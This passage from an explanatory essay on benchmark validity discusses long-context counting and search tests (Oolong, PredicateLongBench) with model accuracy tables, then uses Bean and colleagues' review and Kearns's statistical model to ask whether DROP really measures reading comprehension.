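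Bertsch and colleagues then supplied the correct label with each text, so the model only had to find the relevant items and add them up. This raised the scores of four models by 0.8 to 10.9 points, so misclassification explains little of the difficulty. Remembered answers are also unlikely to explain the scores on *Critical Role*. When the researchers gave three models the episode numbers without the transcripts, the best of nine runs answered 6 of 100 questions correctly.

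One objection is that this kind of counting is unnecessary, because a program could ask a model to label each short text separately and then add up the labels. Bertsch and colleagues accept this but reply that ordinary users upload a large file and ask about it. The transcripts are harder to divide up, because players return to the same event or revise it later. When GPT-5 searched the transcripts in up to five steps, with code available for calculations, it scored 16 to 18 points lower than when it read them whole. Stronger models have appeared since, and some may handle both tasks better.

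### Harder without being longer

In Oolong, longer texts usually contain more items to count, so length and difficulty rise together. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PREDICATELONGBENCH* (Jain and Velingker, 2026) keeps the length at about 128,000 tokens and changes the task. The model receives about 26,000 random eight-letter strings and has to find five consecutive strings that are in alphabetical order. In some versions, the list also contains eight near misses, which are alphabetical runs with two of the middle strings swapped. Other versions use the words of real documents. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with reasoning set to high.

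| Task | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings: find five in order | 97 | 62 | 43 |
| Random strings: find the longest run in order | 23 | 12 | 2 |
| Random strings: find five, with scattered near misses | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Random strings: find five, with near misses beside the target | 98 | 70 | 64 |
| Real documents: find a run in order | 61 | 36 | 6 |
| Real documents: find a run, with scattered near misses | 49 | 36 | 11 |

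Eight near misses almost eliminated correct answers when scattered among random strings, but not when placed next to the target. Jain and Velingker suspect that a cluster stands out, which makes the target easier to find. The effect was much weaker in real documents, where only Opus lost accuracy. Near misses may therefore matter less in ordinary text than the results on random strings suggest.

Accuracy also depended on the number of words. When Jain and Velingker used shorter strings to fit 60,000 of them into the same number of tokens, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 92% to 10%. Both figures come from runs that allowed up to 128,000 tokens of output. The table's figures come from runs with a limit of 16,000, under which GPT-5.4 scored 62% on the standard task. Most failures came from reaching that limit, but raising it did not always help. When the researchers gave Opus 64,000 tokens for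 five questions on which it had run out, it either ran out again or declined to answer.

Random strings have no meaning to understand, and a short program could solve the task at once. The scores are evidence of how thoroughly a model searches without tools, which is only one part of reading. DROP barely tests this part, since its questions need about two facts from a passage of around 200 words. A high DROP score therefore doesn't establish that a model can check thousands of items, rule out near misses or finish within its output limit. R1's results show that failing at those tasks doesn't mean a model misunderstands short passages.

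### What a developer has to show

*Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* lists DROP under "reading". OpenAI labelled it "Reading comprehension & arithmetic", and DeepSeek used it to test reasoning over long documents, even though it has 200-word passages. A developer needs evidence beyond the score to justify any of these labels.

For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks. In 78% of the papers, the designers defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% presented evidence of construct validity, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Two reviewers assessing the same paper agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52), so these percentages are approximate.

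The review ends with eight recommendations, and DROP meets them unevenly.

| Recommendation from Bean and colleagues | How DROP compares |
|---|---|
| Define the ability and measure its parts separately | Its designers named the operations, but a single F1 score combines finding facts with calculating |
| Measure nothing else | Arithmetic and answer format also affect the score |
| Use representative questions | About 40% of the passages are football reports, and every question had to defeat BiDAF |
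| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | Developers who reuse DROP also reuse its wrong reference answers |
| Prepare for contamination | The test set is hidden, but the development set is public |
| Compare models statistically | There are thousands of test questions, but about 16 share each passage, so they are not independent |
| Analyse errors | The designers did this for NAQANet, but each new model makes different errors |
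| Justify the link to the ability | Edited passages and other reading tests would have to support the same conclusion |

Bean and colleagues use GSM8K as an example. Its designers say its difficulty comes from both reading comprehension and logical reasoning, so Bean and colleagues recommend measuring how much each contributes. The same should be done for DROP, and Oolong's experiment with supplied labels suggests a way. A developer could replace each passage with a short list of the relevant facts. If a model scored 92 with the passages and 97 with the lists, about five of the eight points it lost with the passages would be due to difficulty finding the facts. The other three would come from calculation, answer format and faulty questions.

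A developer could also check which other tests' scores correlate with DROP scores, but larger models tend to do better at almost everything, so scores on two tests can rise together even if the tests require different abilities. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) proposes a statistical model that separates the effect of size from that of capabilities. In it, a language model's size affects its capabilities, which determine its benchmark scores, apart from measurement error.

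Factor analysis, a method from psychology, does not account for model size, so the main "ability" it finds in language models is often just size. Methods based on scaling laws, which predict performance from size, do not account for measurement error, so a benchmark's quirks can be mistaken for ability. Kearns fitted both methods, and a new statistical model that accounts for size and measurement error, to results from the Open LLM Leaderboard. The new model fitted the data better than factor analysis on measures that penalise complexity, and it predicted scores on unseen tests more accurately than the scaling-law method.

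To apply this to DROP, a researcher would need many models' scores on DROP, on a plain reading test such as SQuAD and on an arithmetic test such as GSM8K. If, among models of similar size, those that did unusually well on DROP also did unusually well on SQuAD but not on GSM8K, that would support calling DROP a reading test. The opposite pattern would suggest that it mostly measures arithmetic. Without such evidence, R1's 92.2 supports only the claim that, with three examples and room to reason, R1 can usually produce the expected answer to a question about a few facts in a short Wikipedia passage full of numbers.
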